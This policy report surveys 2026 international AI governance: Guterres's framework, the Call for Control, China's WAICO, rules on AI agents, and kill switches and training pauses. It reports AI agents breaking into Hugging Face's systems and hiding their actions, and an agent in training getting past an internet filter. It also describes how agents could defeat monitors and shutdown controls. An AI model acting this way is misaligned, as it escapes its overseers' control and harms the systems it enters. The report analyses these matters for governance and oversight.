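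Independent oversight is the difficult element. If the framework is not regulation, it will give overseers no power to make developers cooperate, and that power will have to come from national law. Guterres has not explained whether the overseers would be national authorities, a UN body or private auditors, or which models count as advanced.

The summit also issued a separate document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, to give countries a shared basic supply of compute. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion to a fund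 for building AI skills and institutions, but Berliner Zeitung found that the declaration named no donors.

Berliner Zeitung also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and it was unclear which governments would formally join the appeal. The summit left out military uses. The hosts had never planned a negotiated text, so the lack of one does not mean the summit fell short of their aims.

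Two other ideas at the summit would give rules some commercial force. Mottley said that a government buying access to a model should be able to cut it off in an emergency. President Macron wants developers to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security as a condition of access to markets. On 20 November, Gill said that 17 states and 10 AI developers supported the call. Three days later, Macron put the figures at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. A condition on market access can influence a company even if its home government has signed nothing, provided that the market is large enough for the company to want to stay. The EU could probably impose such a condition alone, but Barbados would need partners.

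### Duties at each stage

The table shows what each initiative calls for at the six broad stages. "None" means the initiative sets no duty specific to that stage. The Red Lines entries are the organisers' examples and enforcement plan. No entry is binding today.

| Stage | Resolution 78/265 | Red Lines | Call for Control | Singapore's idea | Guterres's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Identify and reduce risks | None | None | None | None |
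| Training | Identify and reduce risks | Do not develop certain systems | None | None | None |
| Testing | Test before deployment | Safety audits | Testing and independent evaluation | Rigorous testing | Common testing methods, independent evaluation |
| Deployment | Refrain from using systems that cannot respect human rights law | Licences, bans on releasing certain systems | None | None | None |
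| Operation | Cease using such systems, allow incident reports | Bans on certain uses | Share reports of serious incidents | Limits on autonomy, human intervention, incident reports | Share reports of serious incidents |
| Retirement | None | None | None | None | None |

Some demands apply to more than one stage. Resolution 78/265 calls for data protection, security and respect for human rights throughout an AI system's lifecycle, including decommissioning. Guterres's "shared safety measures" could apply at any stage once states define them.

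All five proposals include rules for testing and operation. Their testing rules are similar, probably because a test does not commit a government to any particular response, but their rules for operation range from bans to incident reports. The Call for Control, Singapore and Guterres propose no rules for deployment. They want someone to examine the model before release, but have not said that a bad result should prevent the release.

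### A frontier model under the Call for Control

Suppose a company in California plans a model that is much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws, and hopes to sell it to banks in Kenya. Kenya's president signed the Call for Control on the first day, but the United States did not.

Under the Call, a company should have a transparent safety protocol at the design stage. The Call sets no publication date or minimum content for the protocol, so a two-page statement might be enough.

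During training the company has no specific duties, so it need not tell any government that training has begun, how much compute it is using or how it protects the weights from theft. This is a serious gap, because the OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's systems during training and testing. The Call's signatories mention recent incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real systems. Their demand for testing before deployment would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face incident, since it happened partly during testing.

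At the testing stage, independent evaluators examine the model. What they can learn depends largely on whether "sufficient" access means a few days with the finished product or several weeks with its safety filters switched off. With good access, they might find, for example, that the model can break into a hospital network without human help. The proposed institution would convene states to discuss this result if it had set a threshold for the ability, but neither the institution nor the threshold currently exists.

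The company may then release the model anyway without contradicting the Call, which asks only for testing. Kenya could refuse the model if it has a suitable law, but this would do little to stop copies from running there if the company published the weights.

Once the model is in operation, an agent built on it might break into the computer systems of a bank in Nairobi. Kenya should then share an incident report with other governments. The Call does not clearly oblige the company to share the contents of its logs with Kenya, even though they may be the best evidence of the cause.

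Two years later the company replaces the model. The Call has no rule on whether the company must delete the old weights or store them securely, or on how much notice it must give the banks that depend on the system.

Under the Call, a competent outside evaluation before release would still be better than companies assessing themselves, and Kenya's regulators could use the findings. But at nearly every point where the company might prefer to act differently, the outcome depends on national law or the company's goodwill.

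### Whether to enforce existing law first

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, criticised the Call for Control. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told journalists that politicians had misunderstood the problem, because they were losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate and that the companies could carry on as before in the meantime. According to cash.ch, he thinks the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expects that the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

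He has a good case on timing. Berliner Zeitung notes that talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons were extended to 2028 shortly before the Bridgetown summit. A treaty on general-purpose AI would affect far more commercial interests. His argument is also awkward for some of the Call's signatories. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, which can already enforce EU law on general-purpose models without a UN institution.

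Stubb and Støre do not seem to have answered Spielkamp directly, but the Call contains the outline of a reply. Its signatories want industry and governments to "act now". They address their first demand to companies and ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms. Only the proposed institution would have to wait for a long negotiation. On this view, a prosecutor can pursue a company for hacking while diplomats discuss common standards.

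That reply is sound within limits, but the Call doesn't commit signatories to enforcing any existing law. Spielkamp is too confident about deterrence. Hacking laws usually require prosecutors to show what a person intended, which is difficult when an AI agent acts without step-by-step human direction. Fines and prison terms also come after the damage, which a test before release may prevent. European law gives little protection to a bank in Nairobi or Bridgetown whose own government cannot test the model or reach the company that made it.

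Governments that signed the Call could meet much of his objection by requiring independent testing under their own laws while they negotiate. The EU members among them could start most quickly by enforcing the law they already have.

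## China's proposals and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control. Its own proposals date from 2023 and share some of the Call's aims, including testing, human control and help for poorer countries. But they begin with a different complaint, that a few rich countries both own the technology and write the rules for it. In July 2026 China created an institution for these proposals, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has a founding treaty and is based in Shanghai.

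### From the 2023 Initiative to digital sovereignty

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. It is a short statement of principles without legal force. In it, China supports a testing system based on risk levels and asks developers to keep AI under human control. China also claims an equal right for every country, whatever its size or political system, to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. This opposition was clearly aimed at the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier.

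In the Initiative, China also wanted states to discuss, within the UN, an international institution to govern AI. It wanted anyone supplying AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the receiving country. This principle would help a small state that fears foreign manipulation, but it would equally help a government that wants to keep information about its record out of chatbot answers.

China put part of this programme before the General Assembly in resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. The resolution concerns capacity-building, which means developing the training, knowledge and infrastructure a country needs to use AI. It has the widest backing of China's proposals, with some 140 states as co-sponsors and support from the United States. It is also one of the least demanding, because states encourage each other to share technology on mutually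 agreed terms, which the owner can refuse. Like the American-led resolution of March 2024, it covers only non-military AI.

A year later, on 26 July 2025, China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The text in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by describing AI as an "international public good". The plan's 13 parts cover subjects such as digital infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and safety. For safety, it proposes risk assessments, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. It also supports the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the Assembly set up the following month. It sets no deadlines or budgets.

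China proposed WAICO on the same day, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Officials raised the proposal again in June 2026 when they presented the white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

In July 2026 China also issued a position paper on digital sovereignty, a state's claim to decide for itself which digital technologies it develops, buys, allows and regulates. The paper calls for global testing standards for the cyber risks of large models. Testing for these risks is sensible, given that AI agents had just broken into Hugging Face, but global standards are hard to combine with digital sovereignty. A test of whether a model can break into a network convinces other countries only if someone besides the developer and its government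 can repeat it, and a state that insists on full digital sovereignty can refuse outside testers access to the model. States could agree on a common test and each run it at home, much as Guterres wants comparable assessments, but they would then have to trust each other's results.

### The members of WAICO

China had secured no public commitment to join the organization before the signing ceremony, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (RIA Novosti, 2026) lists them all. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). Chinese officials have counted 38 founding members since August, but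 it is unclear which country is the 38th.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
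| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

None of these 37 states belongs to the G7, the EU or the OECD. With the unidentified member, they make up about a fifth of the UN's membership. WAICO has too few members to represent the world, though it has more than the 32 states that had signed the Call for Control by late November.

Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control. Other WAICO members may have joined the Call as its list of signatories grew. The two commitments are compatible because the Call is a political statement about safety and WAICO mainly offers cooperation. South Africa can ask for independent testing of frontier models through the Call and for training and computing power through WAICO.

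Several large developing countries have stayed out of WAICO. Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist who sits on an expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, counts seven of the group's eleven members in WAICO. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion piece in the newspaper Kommersant, she adds that Bangladesh chose to be an observer and Singapore was still considering an invitation. The BRICS leaders welcomed the Shanghai conference in their declaration of 12 September but did not mention the organisation founded just before it.

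### What the founding agreement provides

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The ministry's summary does not mention human rights. Membership is open to every state, and the organisation deals only with civilian AI.

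WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that members would also align national strategies and run joint research and education projects. Neither account suggests that WAICO could inspect a laboratory, license a model or order a company to stop, so it would not be the verifying institution that the Call for Control asks states to explore.

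WAICO has two permanent organs, a council and a secretariat. According to Sytnik, who used the text that Russia's foreign ministry published, each member has one vote in the council. Members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, decide by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 members voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block it. China has no veto, which makes the council formally more equal than the UN Security Council.

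Members have equal votes but not equal influence over what they vote on. The secretariat, which will be based in Shanghai, will probably prepare most proposals. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and form the secretariat, but the agreement does not require regions to take turns. It also does not provide for a permanent, independent scientific body. Countries such as Lesotho have far fewer experts than China, and a small ministry that received a draft standard on testing language models would have to find its own experts or rely on someone else's.

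The funding rules also leave room for donors to influence WAICO. Members pay annual dues, and with the council's approval WAICO can also accept voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals, or earn income from joint projects. According to Sytnik, the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires neither a public register of contributions nor a procedure for conflicts of interest. A cloud company could therefore pay for a project that recommends cloud services. The UN scientific panel also depends on voluntary donors, but it does not write standards that could help its donors sell products. The size of the dues and how members will divide them are not public.

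If members disagree about what the agreement means, they consult each other. There is no compulsory arbitration, so a state that thinks the secretariat has favoured Chinese suppliers cannot take its complaint to a court.

It is unclear how many states must ratify the agreement before it enters into force, or whether it has done so. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to the text of the decision in Beijing Daily, making China the first state to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's decree, but may have confused the two. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still promising to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. Most of the 38 "founding members"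 have therefore signed the agreement but may not yet have any duties.

WAICO's relation to the UN is also unsettled. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as outside the UN system, while Klerk.ru reports that WAICO treats the UN as the central platform. Both may be right, because an organisation can endorse the UN Charter and send delegates to UN meetings without having a formal link like that of the specialised agencies. There is no known agreement giving WAICO such a link.

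Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His friendly remark did not make WAICO a UN body, and it left out a change in China's approach. In 2023 China wanted UN members to discuss an institution, and three years later it founded one with the states that were willing. Founding WAICO this way was much faster than a negotiation that the United States would have resisted, but WAICO has no authority over countries that did not join.

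### How China regulates loss of control at home

China asks more of its own companies than it has asked of other states. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Those rules mostly cover the content a model generates. AI agents raise a different problem because they can delete files, move money or enter other systems. China began to address this in 2026 with a policy on agents in May, plans for a mandatory standard, and version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September.

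These documents have different legal weight. A policy mainly sets priorities for ministries and industries. The first two editions of the Framework, from 2024 and 2025, were technical guidance with no penalties of their own. A mandatory national standard is much stronger, because Chinese law forbids companies from selling products or services that don't meet it. Until China finishes the standard for agents, it will lack the most obvious way to enforce its most specific safety duties.

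The duties are to detect, intervene in, block and recover from dangerous behaviour. For example, an agent that maintains a hospital's servers could start giving itself extra permissions.

1. To detect this, the operator needs logs that the agent cannot alter and an alarm for unusual requests.
2. To intervene, a member of staff must be able to pause the task or take it over.
3. To block the agent, the operator cancels its passwords and cuts its network access, which works only if the agent has not made copies of either.
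4. To recover, the operator finds out what the agent changed and restores the servers from a clean backup.

Every step after the first depends on noticing the problem in time, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide what they were doing. A legal duty to detect such behaviour gives companies a reason to invest in monitoring, but it does not give them a way to catch an agent that understands how the monitor works. The rules are also too new to have a track record.

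Even so, they partly fill a gap in the Call for Control, which concentrates on testing before release and mentions little after it except incident reports. An agent may pass every test and go wrong six months later, when someone connects it to new software. A country could reasonably want both independent tests before release and a working way to interrupt an agent afterwards.

Open-weight models pose a bigger problem for China than for most countries, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. Chinese law does not apply to a firm in Lusaka that runs a downloaded copy. WAICO's support for open-source software could help spread such copies among members that have no rules on loss of control. The organisation could translate China's agent standard, offer it to these members as a template, and help them apply it. This would contribute to safety, but nothing in WAICO's reported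 functions obliges members to adopt such a standard.

### An opening for excluded countries, or a bloc for Chinese exports

Chinese officials present WAICO as a response to the Global South's demands. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. The complaint is fair, since 118 countries take no part in the main discussions outside the UN. WAICO gives its African members a vote on technical standards, which they do not have in the G7 or the OECD.

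WAICO may also bring developing countries practical help. Sytnik argues that the UN can offer legitimacy to 193 states but does not provide chips, cloud capacity or rights to models. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and the use of China's Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review. Flood warnings can save lives whatever the supplier's motives. The training offer is modest, since each of the 118 excluded countries could send only about eight people a year if they shared the places equally. These promises also come from China, so they do not show what WAICO itself will be able to pay for.

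Kazakhstan's reasons for joining fit this reading. Before the signing, Elgeldina reported in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* that the country's digital ministry expected membership to bring access to other countries' experience, more expertise and a smaller technological gap. The ministry saw no negative legal or economic consequences.

The first evidence for the second reading is that no G7 or EU country is a member of WAICO. China also hosts the headquarters and is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives the ratifications. The depositary's work is mostly clerical. The headquarters matters more, because local staff, officials and companies will have the easiest access to the secretariat.

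WAICO membership is most likely to increase Chinese exports through technical standards. If WAICO adopted a method for testing medical chatbots that resembled a Chinese national standard, a health ministry in Zambia might require it in a tender. Chinese suppliers would already comply, while an Indian or American rival would have to pay for new tests. Sytnik describes a long-standing Chinese policy of this sort, in which the government places its experts in standards bodies, signs mutual-recognition agreements and writes national requirements into contracts and aid programmes. China is not alone in wanting this advantage, and European firms gain in the same way when other countries copy EU rules.

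Russia has stated its commercial interest in WAICO most plainly. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, said that taking part would help to promote Russian products and expertise in foreign markets, 72news.ru reported. This shows that at least one founder sees the organisation as a sales channel. It is weaker evidence about China's intentions, and WAICO has not yet published any standards to check for bias towards Chinese firms.

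Xi's speech in Shanghai supports either reading. He asked countries to keep AI under human control and opposed expanding the definition of national security to cover more of AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). A country that cannot buy the chips it wants would agree with the second point for its own reasons, but China would benefit most if Washington relaxed its chip controls.

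Describing WAICO as a bloc fits badly with how its members behave. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June, a month before it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. It has also joined the AI Opportunity Partnership. The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, represented the country in Shanghai and signed the partnership document in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024. The WAICO agreement forbids none of this. According to Sytnik, the pressure to choose comes from the United States, which has drafted a warning that states joining a rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. The warning was still a draft when she wrote, and no state had been expelled.

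On present evidence, WAICO offers its members a real opportunity, but China is well placed to dominate it. Members gain a vote and perhaps some training without giving up their other partners, so calling it an "alternative bloc" is an overstatement. The view that it promotes Chinese AI exports is more plausible, and is compatible with members benefiting, since a country can get useful help and become a customer at the same time. Much depends on rules that the members can still write. They could rotate the chair between regions, cap each donor's share of funding and publish every contribution. China could show good faith by proposing these rules itself.

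India's judgement may matter most. It also wants to represent the Global South, and it hosted the New Delhi summit. Sytnik thinks India might join WAICO if the organization proved truly multilateral and gave members real influence over decisions. She adds that the question may come up in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

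## Pausing, withdrawing and shutting down AI systems

China's planned standard for AI agents would require companies to be able to interrupt a system that misbehaves. Politicians in several other countries want something similar, which they usually call a "kill switch". The term covers at least five actions, which differ in who can take them and how well they work. They include shutdowns, which stop a running AI system or end access to it, and pauses, which temporarily halt training, deployment or both.

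The speeds in the table are rough estimates, because there is little experience of most of these actions.

| Action | Who could order it | What must exist beforehand | Speed | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a running system | The operator, or a court with authority over it | Monitoring, control of network access, a known location | Minutes if the operator cooperates, days or more through a court | Copies elsewhere, backup power |
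| Cut off a country's access | The developer, its home government, or the buyer if the contract allows | A way to tell users apart, substitutes for essential services | Hours | Downloaded copies, foreign accounts, dependence on the model |
| Withdraw a released model | The developer, its home government, or a regulator within its own market | Legal powers, warning for users | Hours to days | Downloaded copies |
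| Halt one training run | The developer, or its government if the law allows | Saved copies of the model, an agreed trigger | Minutes to hours | Work moving to another run, company or country |
| Halt a class of development worldwide | The governments with most of the compute, acting together | A treaty, a clear limit, verification | Months to years | States that stay out, secret training, better algorithms |

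### Stopping a running system

A model in a data centre is fairly easy to stop if its operator cooperates. The operator can disconnect the users or switch off the machines, and third-party data centres currently host nearly all AI systems, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. A model on a laptop or a company's own server is harder to stop, because the shutdown command has to reach that machine and the user may have disabled the command.

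Closing an agent's program may not stop the agent. An agent usually consists of a program that takes actions and a model, often on another machine, that decides which actions to take. If the operator closes the program, a second copy of it may keep using the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may therefore need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. Even then, a payment instruction the agent has already sent may go through.

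If the operator refuses, or cannot regain control, a government might try to cut the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, a court order is the realistic way to compel an unwilling company, and cutting the power is a weak fallback. Officials may not know which building the system is running in, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

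Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Congress has several such bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic damage. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

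The British government has refused to seek the power to shut down AI systems. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems and, in a national security emergency, data centres (ITPro, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, doubts that a kill switch in one country would protect that country from superintelligent systems built in America (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

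Both are right that Britain cannot stop AI in general, but the amendment proposed only a power over British data centres. That power could stop an agent running in Slough, though not development in California, and ministers would need it quickly if the operator did not cooperate.

### Cutting off a country's access

The clearest example so far came in June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Fable models for all foreign nationals. The government was worried that hackers could use the models to find and exploit security flaws. The order used export control rules and also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mondaq. They were off the market for twenty days, according to *'All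 Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

The order took effect quickly, and British users lost the models without warning. It was aimed at foreigners, but everyone lost access because nobody had prepared a way to apply it more narrowly.

Mia Mottley wants buyers to have an emergency cut-off too, as a "condition of sale", Noroeste reported in Spanish. A contract could oblige the seller to close accounts or stop agents when the government asks. This is a reasonable demand, and Caribbean governments could make it more effective by putting the same clause in all their contracts. The clause would cover only what they buy, so it would give them no control over an agent that a criminal rents in another country.

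A government also has to be able to manage without the model it cuts off. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security firm Illumio, told ITPro that a sudden loss of access could disrupt work overnight. Small companies are especially vulnerable because they often rely on one model and cannot afford a second. If a hospital's appointment system depends on the model, ministers may hesitate to cut it off, so they need a substitute or a manual procedure ready beforehand.

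The same dependence makes a foreign government's power to cut off services threatening. In a Proton survey of British and European businesses, 74% said they worried about losing access to services, according to ITPro. Proton benefits from that worry because it sells an alternative to American cloud services, but the June order shows that the worry has a real basis.

### Withdrawing a released model

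Withdrawing a model means making it unavailable to everyone in at least one market. A developer that hosts the model can do this by refusing all requests to it. The EU also has legal powers to withdraw models from its market. Withdrawal is easy to check because any customer can see whether the model still responds.

Withdrawal hardly works for open-weight models. The developer can remove the files from its own site and ask platforms to do the same, but this prevents only some new downloads. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty far stricter than anything governments have proposed, accepts that it is not feasible to stop people using weights that are already public.

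Once an open-weight model has been published, a bad test result can make little difference. A rule that allowed models to be released first and withdrawn later would suit a hosted chatbot, but it would give regulators almost no power over a downloadable model.

### An attack on a bank in Barbados

Suppose someone abroad rents a powerful model from an American company, connects it to an agent and sends the agent to steal from a bank in Bridgetown. The bank notices when unusual payments start going out.

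**Within an hour**, Barbados can protect the bank but cannot stop the agent. The bank can disconnect the affected servers, cancel the stolen passwords and freeze outgoing payments. Internet providers can block the addresses the attack is coming from, though the agent may switch to others. Mottley's condition of sale does not help, because the attacker is the customer. It would help if the bank had bought the agent and it had gone wrong.

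**Within a day**, the bank can ask other banks to return any pending payments. Investigators can try to identify the model the agent uses, but this may be difficult because the traffic will probably come from rented servers and not from the American company. If they identify the company, it could close the attacker's account in minutes, but Barbados can only ask it to. A poorer state might have no incident-response team to do this work.

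Within a month, Barbados can seek help from the American government and the government of the country where the attacker lives, but requests for evidence through the courts often take longer. Barbados could also stop buying the company's services, which would probably hurt Barbadians more than the company.

Barbados is worse off if the attacker downloaded an open-weight model and runs it at home, because no company can then switch the model off. Barbados needs police in the attacker's country to find and seize the machines, and by then another copy may be running in a third country.

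One cheap improvement would be for every frontier developer to keep an emergency contact on duty at all hours and act on verified requests from any government. States could add this to Guterres's framework without waiting for a treaty, although the developers' home governments would have to make it compulsory.

### Halting one training run

A developer can stop a training run with little technical difficulty. Developers save copies of the model at intervals during training, so they can restart from the latest copy and lose only the work done since. The main drawbacks are that chips sit idle and the developer loses time while rivals continue.

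In 2026 two leading developers paused some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

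On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI's August pause ended, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The August pause had evidently not fixed the problem. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with tools. The company gave no fixed end date and promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

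These cases show that companies can stop valuable work at short notice and stay in business. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for a year, or while a competitor was overtaking it. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and no government ordered any of these training pauses.

Outsiders also had little means of checking them. A customer can tell that a hosted model has disappeared, but cannot see whether a cluster of chips is training a new one. METR investigated what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face, which is different from confirming that training had stopped. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check a future pause, provided they could see all the company's computing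 and publish their findings.

### Proposals to slow or halt development

The broadest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), a petition organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The petition does not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met.

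The draft agreement mentioned above is much more specific. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wrote it to show what a worldwide halt might require. Inspectors would monitor training runs of 10²² FLOP or more. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to do that much computing, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to reach the threshold by accident.

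For models made before the agreement, the draft would also ban post-training (adapting a model after its main training) that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. The same sixteen chips would need about ten weeks to do that much computation. People could keep using a model they had already downloaded, but they could not lawfully improve it very much.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that limits based on a model's capabilities would be preferable to limits on compute. Compute is a cruder measure, but a regulator can count it during training, whereas it can test for a capability only once a model has it. A better algorithm can get the same capability from less compute, so the MIRI team would also restrict some research on algorithms. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because governments would have to police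 ideas and small experiments.

The idea of a worldwide limit on computing power predates the latest alarm over AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests that an international agency could lower the limit as algorithms improve, and member countries could restrict exports of advanced chips to non-members. Lowering the limit would reduce the need for research bans, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules.

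Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants something milder, which he calls "pacing". His essay links this goal to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains that training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps:

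- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, so progress could become too fast for people to understand. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm like the one at Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He has unusual access to the technology, but the incident does not establish the date or scale he forecasts. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

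In November he called pausing or stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. Depending on where lawmakers set them, these limits could stop a particular training run, so pacing and pausing may differ less in practice than he suggests.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the industry should not police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. This is a good reason to give the decision to someone else, but not to dismiss the proposal, since Amodei also asks governments to make other companies accept embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi, by contrast, thinks that even Anthropic's best safety practices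 are badly inadequate (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Some of this language has reached the UN. Ten days after Amodei's first essay, Guterres asked the General Assembly to create the conditions for "responsible pacing of AI" (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). The six-element framework he put forward in Bridgetown did not include pacing.

The Call for Control deliberately does not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to Infocom. President Stubb hoped that the United States and China would eventually join, and a request to stop would have made that less likely. As a result, the signatories have no agreed way to stop work on a model that fails the common tests.

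### Building the ability before deciding to use it

Governments can prepare for a pause without first agreeing that one is necessary. Stock exchanges similarly set rules for suspending trading in advance, to avoid arguing about the procedure while prices are collapsing.

For AI, the preparations would include a register of large data centres, a named official who can act, and a court able to hear an urgent case. Companies would need tested ways to stop agents and interrupt training. Hospitals, banks and power companies would need to know how to manage without a model. Even if nobody orders a pause, most of these measures would help with an ordinary cyberattack or a data centre failure.

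The evidence from 2026 supports this approach. Anthropic could not apply the June order only to foreigners because it had no way to identify them, and Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not rely on being able to cut power quickly. Both problems would be hard to solve in an emergency, but fairly ordinary administrative work could solve them beforehand.

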